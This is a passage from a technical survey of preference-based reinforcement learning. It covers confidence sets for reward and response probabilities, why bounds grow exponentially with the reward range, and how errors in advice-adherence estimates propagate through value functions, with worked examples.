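An ellipsoid based on the actual curvature at ŵ would avoid κ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prefer the cruder one because updating it after each answer takes little computation and doesn't require recalculating every slope when ŵ changes.

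### General classes of models

The likelihood method still works when reward is not a weighted sum of known features, as long as the candidate reward functions include the true one. Suppose there are N candidates. Each candidate's likelihood, divided by that of the true model, is again a martingale starting at 1. By the maximal inequality and a union bound, the chance that any of these ratios ever reaches N/δ is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set of candidates whose log-likelihood is within ln(N/δ) of the best contains the true one at every sample size. The planner then bounds the probability of an answer to a new question by the lowest and highest predictions in the set.

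A similar set uses each candidate's total squared error, which is the sum of squared differences between its predicted probabilities and the answers, coded 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma shows that the candidates within ½ ln(N/δ) of the smallest total also form a valid set. For a single repeated question, this set gives an interval of the Hoeffding form, while the likelihood set gives one of the KL form. The squared-error set therefore doesn't become narrower when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as the likelihood set does. Its advantage is that the candidates can be response probabilities themselves, with no link function. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) builds such a set for a general class of preference functions and proves that it holds in all rounds.

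Most useful classes are infinite, and for these the *covering number* replaces N. It is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class makes nearly the same predictions as one of them. For weights of length at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, it is at most 201^d, where d is the number of features. This bound is about 40,000 for two features and more than 10^9,000 for 4,096, but only its logarithm enters the threshold, and the logarithm grows in proportion to d. The covering number accounts for overfitting, since a class with more distinct models is more likely to contain one that fits the answers well by luck.

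Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give an explicit threshold for general classes under the Bradley–Terry model:

β = 5/2 + 60(2S + 1) ln( 𝒩(e + ln(1 + t))/δ ),

where 𝒩 is a covering number, t is the round and every reward lies between −S and S. The constants are very large. Take S = 1 and 1,000 candidates, and suppose that people answer "yes" to one question 70% of the time. One candidate predicts 0.7 and another predicts 0.5. The printed threshold rules out the second only after about 27,000 answers, while ln(N/δ) does so after about 120. The formula is useful for showing how the threshold grows with the class, but a finite class has no need of it.

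Even when the covering number is small, answers to past questions may barely constrain the probability for the next one. Consider a set of 1,000 questions and 1,001 models. One model assigns a probability of 0.5 to every question, and each of the others assigns 0.9 to a different question and 0.5 to the rest. The natural logarithm of the number of models is only 6.9, yet a learner that has found a probability of 0.5 for 999 of the questions still cannot tell whether the probability for the last one is 0.5 or 0.9.

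The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this difficulty. A question counts as new if two models in the class can nearly agree on all the previous questions and still clearly disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every question is new. It is 1,000 in the example above and roughly d, up to a logarithmic factor, for linear models. If every question can have its own unrelated probability, it equals the number of questions, because an answer to one reveals nothing about the others. The eluder dimension limits how often a learner that predicts well on past questions can be badly wrong about the next. The learner doesn't need it to construct the set, and it appears only in proofs about how quickly the intervals shrink on the questions the learner picks.

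The usual definition of the dimension suits answers with a constant amount of noise. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, for yes/no answers with a logistic link, a dimension defined this way must grow with κ, which exceeds 22,000 at S = 5. They instead measure disagreement on past questions by the loss in log-likelihood, and disagreement on the new question by the squared difference in reward times the slope of the logistic function at the true reward difference. The dimension for linear rewards then no longer depends on κ.

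### Kernel sets

Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting, such as the temperature of a room, by asking people to compare pairs of settings. Researchers in this field often have no list of features, but they can say which settings are similar. They can express this with a *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two settings. The kernel defines a large family of reward functions and a norm that is small for functions that give similar settings similar rewards.

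Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, assume that the true function has norm at most B and build their confidence set from the likelihood of the comparisons. B replaces the bound on the length of w, and the covering number of the set of functions with norm at most B replaces N. Since a suitable B is rarely known, they suggest doubling it whenever the best likelihood looks too low.

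The set is usable even though the family has infinitely many dimensions. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explains that the highest value any function in the set takes at a new option depends only on the options already tried and the new one, so finding it after s observations is an optimisation over s + 1 numbers.

The guarantee still depends on the threshold. In *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the set contains all functions whose log-likelihood is within β of the best, but β is chosen to reflect the user's prior belief, so it does not correspond to any particular δ.

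Other kernel methods give an estimate and a width directly. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) fits the yes/no answers by least squares with a penalty on the norm. Its widths hold at all times and apply to the Borda function, the average chance that an answer beats a random alternative. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) fits a logistic model instead. Its width formula multiplies the penalty parameter by κ, as if each answer were κ times as noisy as a direct measurement of reward.

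### Bounds for neural networks

Reward models for language models are usually neural networks in which training adjusts every layer, so neither fixed features nor a fixed kernel describes them. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to nonlinear rewards, but the extension adds a term under the square root that does not shrink as n grows. This term includes α₂B²/γ, where α₂ bounds the reward's curvature in the parameters. With γ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.1, this part alone equals B², so up to the constant C, the bound never improves on the starting assumption that the parameters have length at most B.

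Chen, Chen and colleagues identify other obstacles to computing such bounds. For a nonlinear reward, the data covariance contains gradients at the true parameters, which are unknown. Bounds for general reward classes depend on the complexity of the class, and often on a coverage measure that compares the true reward with every other reward in the class.

The bound replaces the gradients at the true parameters with computable gradients at the learned ones. It shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons, n, grows, but only under demanding conditions. The network must be able to represent the true reward exactly, and the user must know limits on the reward's gradient, its second derivatives and how fast those second derivatives change. The number of comparisons must also exceed a value n* that the theorem does not give.

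The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the gradients must also be positive, which means that the comparisons give some information about every direction in parameter space. This is impossible if there are more parameters than comparisons, as in a reward model with billions of parameters. More data may not fix this. In a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged), doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every reward the same, so no comparison can distinguish the two sets of parameters.

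The theorem also limits B. Let b₁ bound the gradient's length and b₂ bound the second derivatives. Since the smallest eigenvalue is at most 4b₁²/d, the printed condition requires b₂B to be less than b₁/(4d). The gradient can change by at most b₂B between the centre and the edge of the allowed region. For a network with 84 parameters, this change must be less than 1/336 of b₁, so the network has to be almost linear in its parameters.

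Chen, Chen and colleagues used a network of that size, with comparisons generated from the known reward of a simulated running robot. The network has no bias in its output layer, because a bias would cancel in every comparison and make the smallest eigenvalue zero. After training on 100 comparisons, the network predicted 73% of 10,000 preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised this to 77%, and adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. The eigenvalue was a good guide to which data to collect, but the researchers measured only accuracy and correlation with the true reward and did not test the bound.

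## How does uncertainty about answers become uncertainty about reward?

A planner that learns from comparisons needs bounds on reward, but people's answers only bound a response probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B with probability p, the reward gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(p/(1 − p)). Applying this formula to both ends of an interval for p gives an interval for the gap. The conversion magnifies errors, most of all when one option is far better than the other, so the interval for the gap can be much less informative than the interval for p. Advice needs no conversion, because the planner uses the adherence level θ directly as a probability.

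### Inverting the link function

At a gap of g, the logistic function has slope σ′(g) = p(1 − p), so a small change in the gap changes the probability by σ′(g) times as much. In the other direction,

error in the gap ≈ (error in the probability) / σ′(g), where 1/σ′(g) = 2 + e^g + e^(−g).

The factor 1/σ′(g) is 4 when two answers are equally good and grows like e^g for large gaps. The constant γ in the ellipsoid is the smallest value σ′(g) can take. The last two columns of the table give the approximate number of answers needed to determine the gap to within ±0.5 at δ = 0.05, first with Hoeffding's inequality and then with a normal approximation that uses the variance.

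| Reward gap | Response probability | 1/σ′ | Answers, Hoeffding | Answers, using the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 670 | 150 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 170,000 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 3.6 billion | 340,000 |

Hoeffding's interval has the same width for every p, so the number of answers needed grows with the square of the factor 1/(p(1 − p)). An interval that adapts to the variance needs far fewer answers at large gaps, where answers are more predictable. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives a standard error of 1/√(n·p(1 − p)) for the gap. The number of answers needed then grows in proportion to the factor itself, which is still exponential in the gap.

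*Reviving The Classics*, a 2025 paper on choosing which comparisons to collect, makes the same point using Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveal about a parameter. By this measure, a comparison is most informative when the two options have very different features but the outcome is hard to predict, so that p(1 − p) is large.

In the running example, the Hoeffding interval of 0.564 to 0.836 becomes an interval of about 0.26 to 1.63 for the reward gap, which is estimated at 0.85. This second interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the logistic curve flattens as p approaches 1.

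With 97 "yes" answers out of 100, the Hoeffding interval is 0.834 to 1. The gap is at least 1.6 but has no finite upper bound, because ln(p/(1 − p)) goes to infinity as p approaches 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval, 0.915 to 0.994, gives a gap of 2.4 to 5.1. If all 100 people answer "yes", even that interval reaches 1, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Any finite upper bound must then come from an assumption, such as a limit on the size of the rewards.

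### Comparisons determine only differences

Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that neural-network versions of the Bradley-Terry model can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as in the set-up of *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The constant does not affect which answer is best for a given prompt, but it makes the reward of a single answer a poor choice of quantity for a confidence interval.

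Zhu and colleagues remove some of the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero. This is harmless when every answer has its own weight, because adding the same amount to every weight leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With other features, the condition can exclude the true weights. In the accuracy-and-warmth example, the comparisons determine both weights, and the estimates of 0.405 and 0.847 do not sum to zero.

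A second device works for any features. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has the feature difference (0, 1), so the data covariance has a 1 in the second diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, and the data contain no information about the first weight. To bound the reward of the first answer alone, the planner multiplies the radius of the ellipsoid by √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), where λ is the small number added to the diagonal of the covariance. The multiplier is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

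Subtracting a reference vector v = (1, 0), the features of the second answer, from both sets of features lowers every reward by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The planner now uses each reward's difference from the reference, which can be estimated from the data, instead of its level, which cannot. The first answer's features become (0, 1), and the multiplier is 1/√(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1. The second answer's features become (0, 0), so its reward is zero by definition and has no error.

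As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. When there are many prompts, another natural choice is the average feature vector of a *reference policy*, a fixed policy such as the language model before preference training. The planner then measures every policy by how much it improves on the reference. This improvement is an average of differences between answers to the same prompt.

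### Why bounds grow exponentially with the range of rewards

Let R_max be the largest possible gap between two rewards. A standard analysis of an optimistic learner bounds the learner's regret by the sum of its errors in reward, then converts these into errors in response probability, which can be bounded from the data. The conversion must hold even at the largest gap, so it multiplies the probability errors by 1/σ′(R_max), or roughly e^(R_max).

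Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, analyse a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their bound on suboptimality after T comparisons contains the factor e^(2R_max)/√T. The number of comparisons needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows like e^(4R_max), and raising R_max from 2 to 5 multiplies it by about 163,000. They describe the exponential as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Kim and colleagues also have an exponential factor, roughly the square of the inversion factor at the largest gap, but treat it as a constant because they assume bounded rewards.

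Large gaps occur in ordinary cases. If a question has one correct solution, people may prefer it to a wrong one 99.99% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 9.2.

Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the exponential scaling comes from a weakness in how earlier algorithms collect data. Many of these algorithms compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better than the reference, it wins almost every comparison, and the results provide little information about how to improve it further.

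Suppose a weak answer has reward 0 and two good answers have rewards 5 and 7. The good answers beat the weak one 99.3% and 99.9% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 870 comparisons of each good answer with the weak one, even with a normal approximation that uses the variance. If people compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. At that observed rate, a Hoeffding interval excludes 1/2 after 13 comparisons.

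Drawing both answers from the current policy would avoid the weak opponent, but Xie and colleagues warn that this can stop the learner from exploring. If the current policy almost never produces the best answer, nobody gets to judge it.

### A bonus on probabilities and a stronger opponent

SE-POPO, an algorithm by Mingyu Chen and colleagues, changes both the exploration bonus and the opponent. It repeatedly runs a subroutine called POPO for T rounds against a fixed opponent. In each round, POPO draws one answer from its current policy and one from the opponent, collects a preference between them, and refits the reward by maximising the log-likelihood of all the preferences plus α times a bonus. This bonus is the predicted probability that the best policy beats the opponent, whereas earlier optimistic algorithms use the best policy's predicted reward.

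POPO's target is therefore a win rate, and the planner can bound its shortfall without inverting the link function. The total shortfall over T rounds is of order √(dT), where d is the number of features, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the penalty on leaving the reference policy. R_max does not appear in this bound. The printed theorem sets α to ½√(d ln(T/d)/(T ln(N/δ))), where N is the number of candidate reward functions, but the fraction under the root is upside down. With the printed value, one term in the proof grows like T^(3/2).

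A good win rate against a weak opponent is still compatible with a large shortfall in reward. A lemma identifies when the conversion is safe. Let y* be the best answer, y the policy's answer and y′ the opponent's. If r(y) − r(y′) is at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof compares P(y beats y′), which the condition keeps below 0.75, with P(y* beats y′), which is at least 0.5. If the first is below 0.45 or the second is above 0.8, they differ by at least 0.05, and the bound holds because no reward gap exceeds R_max. Otherwise both lie between 0.45 and 0.8, where the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.149, so inverting it multiplies the error by less than 7. At R_max = 10, the lemma's multiplier is 200, compared with 22,000 for worst-case inversion. When R_max is below about 4.5, worst-case inversion gives the smaller multiplier.

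SE-POPO satisfies the condition by replacing the opponent with POPO's latest output at regular intervals. While the opponent is weak, the best answer beats it nearly every time. If POPO reaches a 90% win rate, its answer is typically better than the opponent's by about 2.2 units of reward. Each replacement therefore raises the opponent's reward by at least a constant amount, and after about R_max replacements that reward is usually within 1 of the best answer's. The lemma then applies to the final run. In total, SE-POPO needs on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the optimal value, ignoring logarithmic factors.

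The theorem assumes that the response probability, rather than the reward, is a weighted sum of d known features. If the reward is such a sum, the Bradley–Terry probability generally isn't, and representing it that way may take many more features. Mingyu Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to general classes by replacing d with a complexity measure related to the eluder dimension. The growth in R_max is then polynomial only if this measure does not grow exponentially with R_max. The usual eluder dimension does grow exponentially for a logistic link, according to a lower bound that Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite.

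Later work still uses a bonus on the probability scale. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lets the opponent change in every round and adds the uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward gap before applying σ, so the optimistic value cannot exceed 1. The regret bound in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds but contains a different exponential factor, e^(2η), where η is the inverse of the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

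### What the experiments measured

Mingyu Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using a reward model instead of human raters. They compared SE-POPO with ordinary iterative DPO and with XPO, Xie and colleagues' algorithm.

| After three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Average reward on held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
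| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are public tests in which another language model judges the answers. SE-POPO came first on all four measures, but the margins on held-out prompts are small. The researchers also chose the bonus size based on AlpacaEval results, so the lead there is less convincing.

The experiments do not test the theorem, because the researchers did not vary the range of rewards and they took both answers in each comparison from the latest model. In the third iteration they also set the bonus to zero for both XPO and SE-POPO, so all three methods then trained on the same objective from different starting points.

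A separate experiment is more relevant to the choice of opponent. The researchers ran two versions of iterative DPO, one drawing both answers from the current model and the other drawing one of them from the initial model. After three iterations, the two versions beat the initial model at similar rates, 91.2% and 89.4%, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The printed table has these two rewards swapped, judging by the main results and the accompanying discussion.) One would expect this pattern if win rates against a weak opponent hide large differences in reward.

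### Reward as the majority answer

Some objectives avoid the inversion. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) ask people whether an action is good or bad in a given state. They define the reward as 1 if the probability of "good" is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise, so the reward depends only on which side of 1/2 the probability is on. If 70 of 100 answers are "good", the interval of 0.564 to 0.836 lies entirely above 1/2, so the reward is 1 unless this is one of the few intervals that miss the true probability.

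The number of answers needed to identify the majority answer reliably depends on the *margin*, the smallest distance between the true probability p and 1/2. Suppose the margin is known to be at least 0.2. With 47 answers, the Hoeffding half-width at δ = 0.05 is just under 0.2, so the observed majority is correct with probability at least 95%. This bound is conservative, since at p = 0.7 the majority of 47 answers would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. With a margin of 0.02, the same guarantee requires about 4,600 answers.

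If the planner doesn't know the margin, it has to collect answers until the interval excludes 1/2. At a true probability of 0.7, it needs up to 185 answers to be 95% sure of excluding 1/2, because the observed share may fall below 0.7. If it checks the interval after every answer, it also needs a time-uniform interval.

Kong and Yang extend the idea to many states and actions by sharing one model of the response probability across them. To select each question, their algorithm considers the candidate models whose predictions nearly match on the questions already selected, and picks the question on which those models' predictions differ most. The selection doesn't depend on the answers, so people can answer all the questions in one batch and the learner cannot bias the counts by stopping early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward is correct for every state and action in the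 pool. The number of questions grows like 1/margin² but does not depend on ε, the accuracy required of the final policy, because an exactly correct reward needs no refinement.

In a small simulation, this way of choosing questions needed about 70 answers to find a policy within 0.02 of the best, while passive learning needed about 200. With a fixed number of questions, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.005 as the margin rose from 0.02 to 0.1.

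However, an action that 71% of people call good and one that 99% call good receive the same reward, so the reward does not favor the second. The guarantee also requires the margin to hold for every state and action, so it does not apply if people are evenly divided about any state-action pair.

### Win probability as the goal

Another option is to make the response probability the goal, as in the whole-episode setting of Chatterji and colleagues. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do something similar for comparisons in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They assume no underlying reward and look for a policy that does well against every competitor, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Without the penalty, such a policy wins at least half the time against any other. It exists even in the earlier example, where three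 people's rankings of A, B and C form a cycle. There, a policy that picks each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent.

For a fixed dataset of n comparisons and N candidate preference functions, Ye and colleagues bound the shortfall in this objective by

4β√(C/n), with β² = 2 ln(N/δ),

where C measures coverage, or how well the data represent the comparisons that matter for the best policy. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires about 32,000 comparisons. The formula contains neither the slope of a link function nor a range of rewards.

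Predicting preferences without a reward can also be more accurate. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. The preference model ranked 94.8% of reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. In the other categories, the two differed by less than two percentage points.

If a Bradley–Terry reward exists, a policy that does well against every competitor also earns a high reward. One competitor always gives the best answer, and a policy whose answer has a reward lower by g beats it with a probability that is σ(g) − 1/2 below one half. Without the penalty, the expected shortfall in reward is therefore at most R_max/(σ(R_max) − 1/2) times the shortfall in win probability. At R_max = 10, this multiplier is about 20, compared with 22,000.

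The exponential can still enter through C. In the earlier example, if a dataset compares the answers worth 5 and 7 only with the answer worth 0, two Bradley–Terry models can give nearly the same probabilities for every recorded comparison and still rank the two good answers differently. Changing the objective removes the inversion from the formula, but the planner still needs comparisons between answers of similar quality.

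## How do errors in response probabilities add up in the value function?

A planner ranks policies by their values, so an error in a reward or an adherence level can change the ranking if it shifts a value far enough. An error in a reward matters only at the steps where the policy collects that reward, but an error in an adherence level also changes which situations the planner predicts will come next, so it can affect the value of the rest of the episode.

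### Errors in reward

Suppose the system knows how each situation leads to the next and is unsure only about the rewards. A given policy then follows the same path under the true and the estimated rewards, and its value is the sum of the expected rewards along that path. The error in the value is therefore a sum too:

V̂ − V = Σ E[ r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) ],

where the sum runs over the H steps and the average E is over the situations and actions the policy produces. If no reward is off by more than ε, the value is off by at most Hε. Chen, Chi and colleagues prove the equivalent for tasks with no fixed end, in which each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. The same limit applies to the value of the best policy, even if the best policy differs between the two reward functions.

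When each episode gets a single good/bad label, the error in the value has no factor of H, because it equals the average error in the probability of a "good" label over the episodes the policy produces.

Errors at different steps can cancel. In the accuracy-and-warmth example, the ellipsoid allows an error of up to ±0.98 for one unit of warmth. Over a ten-turn conversation, a policy's answers might always be one unit more accurate than the reference policy's, and alternately one unit warmer and one unit cooler. Bounding each turn separately and adding the results gives ±9.8. But the ten differences sum to ten units of accuracy and no warmth, so any error in the weight for warmth cancels, and the ellipsoid gives ±0.98 for the whole conversation. A planner that works with a policy's total features can therefore get a much narrower bound than one that works turn by turn.

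Rewards learned from comparisons include an unknown constant. It cancels between two policies only if their episodes are equally long. If a policy can lengthen its episodes, adding 5 to every reward favours the longer episodes.

### The adherence model

In the model of Chen and colleagues, the person takes the recommended action with probability θ and otherwise chooses among the other actions in the usual proportions. If b is the probability that the person would take the recommended action without advice, then advice multiplies the habitual probability of each other action by (1 − θ)/(1 − b).

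*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) uses a slightly different mixture. With probability θ the person follows the algorithm's recommendation, and otherwise the person acts out of habit, which may also lead to the recommended action. The player who goes sharply up 20% of the time without advice and 70% of the time with it has an adherence level of 0.7 in Chen and colleagues' model but 0.625 in this one, since 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7. Counting how often people take the recommended action gives an estimate of the 0.7. Converting that estimate to the second definition requires knowing b, the probability of taking the action without advice, then subtracting b and dividing by 1 − b. With b = 0.2, the interval of 0.564 to 0.836 becomes 0.455 to 0.795. The rest of this section uses Chen and colleagues' definition.

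Both models hold θ fixed over time, but two other papers let adherence change. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), a patient's adherence depends on an engagement level that past adherence raises or lowers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a follow-or-ignore mixture in which the following rate grows with use. It also notes that such mixtures leave out a driver who may infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and take a third route.

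### The simulation lemma

Fix a policy for the machine. For a situation in which it gives advice at step h, let F be the expected total reward from that step onward if the person follows the advice, and I the expected total if the person ignores it. Both include the reward at this step and the value of everything after it. The value of the situation is then

V = θF + (1 − θ)I.

Now let a planner use an estimate θ̂ in place of θ, with everything else correct, and mark its results with hats. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

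V̂ − V = (θ̂ − θ)(F̂ − Î) + [ θ(F̂ − F) + (1 − θ)(Î − I) ].

The reward at this step is the same in F̂ and F, so the two differ only in the values they assign to later situations. The square bracket is therefore the expected value error at the next step, given how the person really behaves. Applying the same formula to that error, and so on until the end of the episode, leaves

V̂ − V = Σ E[ (θ̂ − θ)(F̂ − Î) ],

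where the sum is over steps and the average is over the true paths. Each step contributes the error in θ times the value difference between following and ignoring. The formula is exact, so the contributions can also cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. It is a special case of the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced for general models in 2002.

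Steps at which the machine gives no advice add no error, because θ doesn't affect what happens there. This is a minor reason to give less advice. Chen and colleagues give another reason, that constant advice annoys people, and they let the planner subtract a penalty β for each piece of advice. They prove that wherever the best policy still gives advice, doing so and continuing optimally is worth at least β more than giving no advice for the rest of the episode. In Flappy Bird with β = 0.3, the machine gave almost no advice to a star-chasing player in the first part of the map, which has many stars and very few walls.

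### Two ten-step tasks

Two tasks show how much the total error can vary. Both have ten steps and the same θ at every step. The system has estimated θ at 0.7 from 100 answers.

In the *separate* task, following the advice earns 1, ignoring it earns 0.4, and the next piece of advice arrives either way. A music service that suggests ten songs is a rough example. The value is 10 × (0.4 + 0.6θ), or 4 + 6θ.

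In the *chain* task, following earns 1, but the first refusal earns nothing and ends the episode. An example is a ten-session course that people never return to after skipping a session. The person collects the k-th reward only by following k times in a row, so the value is θ + θ² + … + θ¹⁰.

| Value at | θ = 0.564 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.836 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate task | 7.4 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Chain task | 1.29 | 2.27 | 4.24 |

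With the same interval for θ, the value of the separate task could be about 10% lower or higher than the estimate. The value of the chain task could be 43% lower or 87% higher.

The lemma explains the difference. In the separate task, a refusal at any step lowers that step's reward by 0.6 and doesn't affect later steps. If the planner uses a response probability of 0.836 when the true one is 0.7, each step adds 0.136 × 0.6, or about 0.08, to the value error, and ten steps add about 0.8.

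In the chain task, a refusal also rules out every later reward. With θ̂ = 0.836, the planner computes an expected reward of 4.08 from the last nine steps, so at the first step it assigns a value of 5.08 to following and zero to ignoring. That step adds 0.136 × 5.08, or 0.69, to the error. Later steps add less because fewer rewards remain and the person is less likely to get that far. The first three steps account for 1.46 of the total error of 1.98.

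In the chain task, errors in θ matter most when people are reliable. Near θ = 0.7, a small change in θ changes the value by about 10 times as much. The multiplier is 30 at 0.9 and 55 at 1, while in the separate task it is always 6. Because the chain's multiplier grows with θ, its range extends further above the estimate than below it.

Many real tasks fall in between. A driver who misses a turn loses a few minutes, and then the navigation system finds a new route. How much of the future a refusal changes is important for planning, and it can't be inferred from the length of the episode.

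### The worst case over all tasks

A planner that knows nothing about the cost of a refusal can only assume the worst. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, following and ignoring differ by at most the number of steps left, so an error of Δ in every θ shifts the value by at most

Δ(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ΔH(H + 1)/2.

For ten steps and Δ = 0.136, this bound is 7.5, nearly four times the error in the chain task. From 14 steps on, it exceeds H, the largest possible value, so it no longer constrains the error.

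Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this looseness to the usual proof, which counts the same lost probability more than once. They write the standard bound for H steps as ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4, where ε_R limits the error in the expected reward at each step and ε_T limits the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that the error in each next-state probability is the error in θ times the difference that following the advice makes to that probability. So ε_R is at most Δ and ε_T is at most 2Δ, and substituting these limits into the bound gives the formula above.

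Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap* between the true and the predicted distribution over situations, meaning the probability that the two have in common. After one step the overlap is at least 1 − ε_T/2, and each further step keeps at least that fraction of what was left. The overlap after t steps is therefore at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which approaches zero but can never become negative. Their bound is

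H − (1 − ε_R)·(2/ε_T)·(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H),

which comes to 5.1 in the example. It cannot be improved without further information, because one pair of models reaches it exactly. That pair is the chain task with a true θ of 1 and an estimate of 0.864, where the true value is 10 and the predicted value is 4.9.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the simulation lemma that reward errors are less serious than dynamics errors, because the bound grows with the horizon for reward errors and with the square of the horizon for dynamics errors. This compares only worst cases. In the separate task, an error in θ adds up exactly as a reward error does.

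*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the tightness result to mean that further progress has to come from how the system learns its model, not from a closer analysis of the bound. That is true if the planner has only the two error limits, but an advice-giving planner can also compute how much following its advice differs from ignoring it in each situation.

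### Upper and lower value functions

Errors in value matter because they can make the planner choose the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr note that if a planner picks the policy that looks best in a wrong model, that policy's suboptimality is at most the sum of its own value error and that of the truly best policy. A planner with intervals for the response probabilities can improve on bounding these errors in advance by carrying the intervals through the calculation, which gives an upper and a lower value for each situation.

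The planner builds on the standard backward recursion for a known model. It sets the value after the last step to zero, then moves from step H to step 1, adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next situation at each step. With an interval from L to U for each θ, the planner runs this recursion twice.

For the upper function, it computes F and I for each piece of advice using the upper values at the next step. The value of giving the advice is I + θ(F − I), which is linear in θ, so it is largest at one end of the interval:

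- I + U(F − I) if following is at least as good as ignoring
- I + L(F − I) if following is worse

The planner compares these numbers with the value of silence. The largest becomes the upper value of the situation, and the choice that produced it becomes part of the policy.

For the lower function, the planner keeps that policy and recomputes F and I with the lower values at the next step. It then uses the opposite ends, L if following is at least as good and U if it is worse. If every interval contains its true θ, then at every step

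lower value ≤ value of the policy ≤ value of the best policy ≤ upper value.

In the chain task, the upper value function is 0.84 with one step left, 1.53 with two and 4.24 with ten. The lower value function is 0.56, 0.88 and 1.29 for the same numbers of steps.

The general method is *interval value iteration*. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that it converges to bounds on the value of a fixed policy or of the best policy, over all models within the intervals. In general, the algorithm has to rank many possible next situations, each with its own probability interval, by their current values to decide which probabilities to raise or lower. Advice has only two outcomes, so the planner just checks whether F or I is larger.

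The names can mislead because the algorithm in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an upper and a lower function for another purpose. Both functions assume the least favourable probabilities and converge to a single worst-case value from above and below. The distance between them measures how far the computation is from finished, not how much uncertainty the data leave.

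### When the endpoint changes from step to step

An example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet shows why the planner has to check at every step which end of the confidence interval to use. A doctor can choose an established treatment, which gives a reward of 1 in every later period, or a new one, which gives a bonus of 0.1. After the new treatment, the right follow-up gives a reward of 1 in every later period, and the wrong one gives −1. Each period counts half as much as the one before. By habit, the doctor uses the established treatment, but would choose the wrong follow-up after the new one. The algorithm recommends the new treatment and then the right follow-up.

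Acting on habit gives the doctor a value of 0.5, and following all the advice gives 0.55. At an adherence level of θ, the value with advice is 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95), which is 0.325 at θ = 0.7. The advice would be the best possible if the doctor always followed it, but at θ = 0.7 it is worse than giving no advice, because it leads to a situation that the doctor often handles badly.

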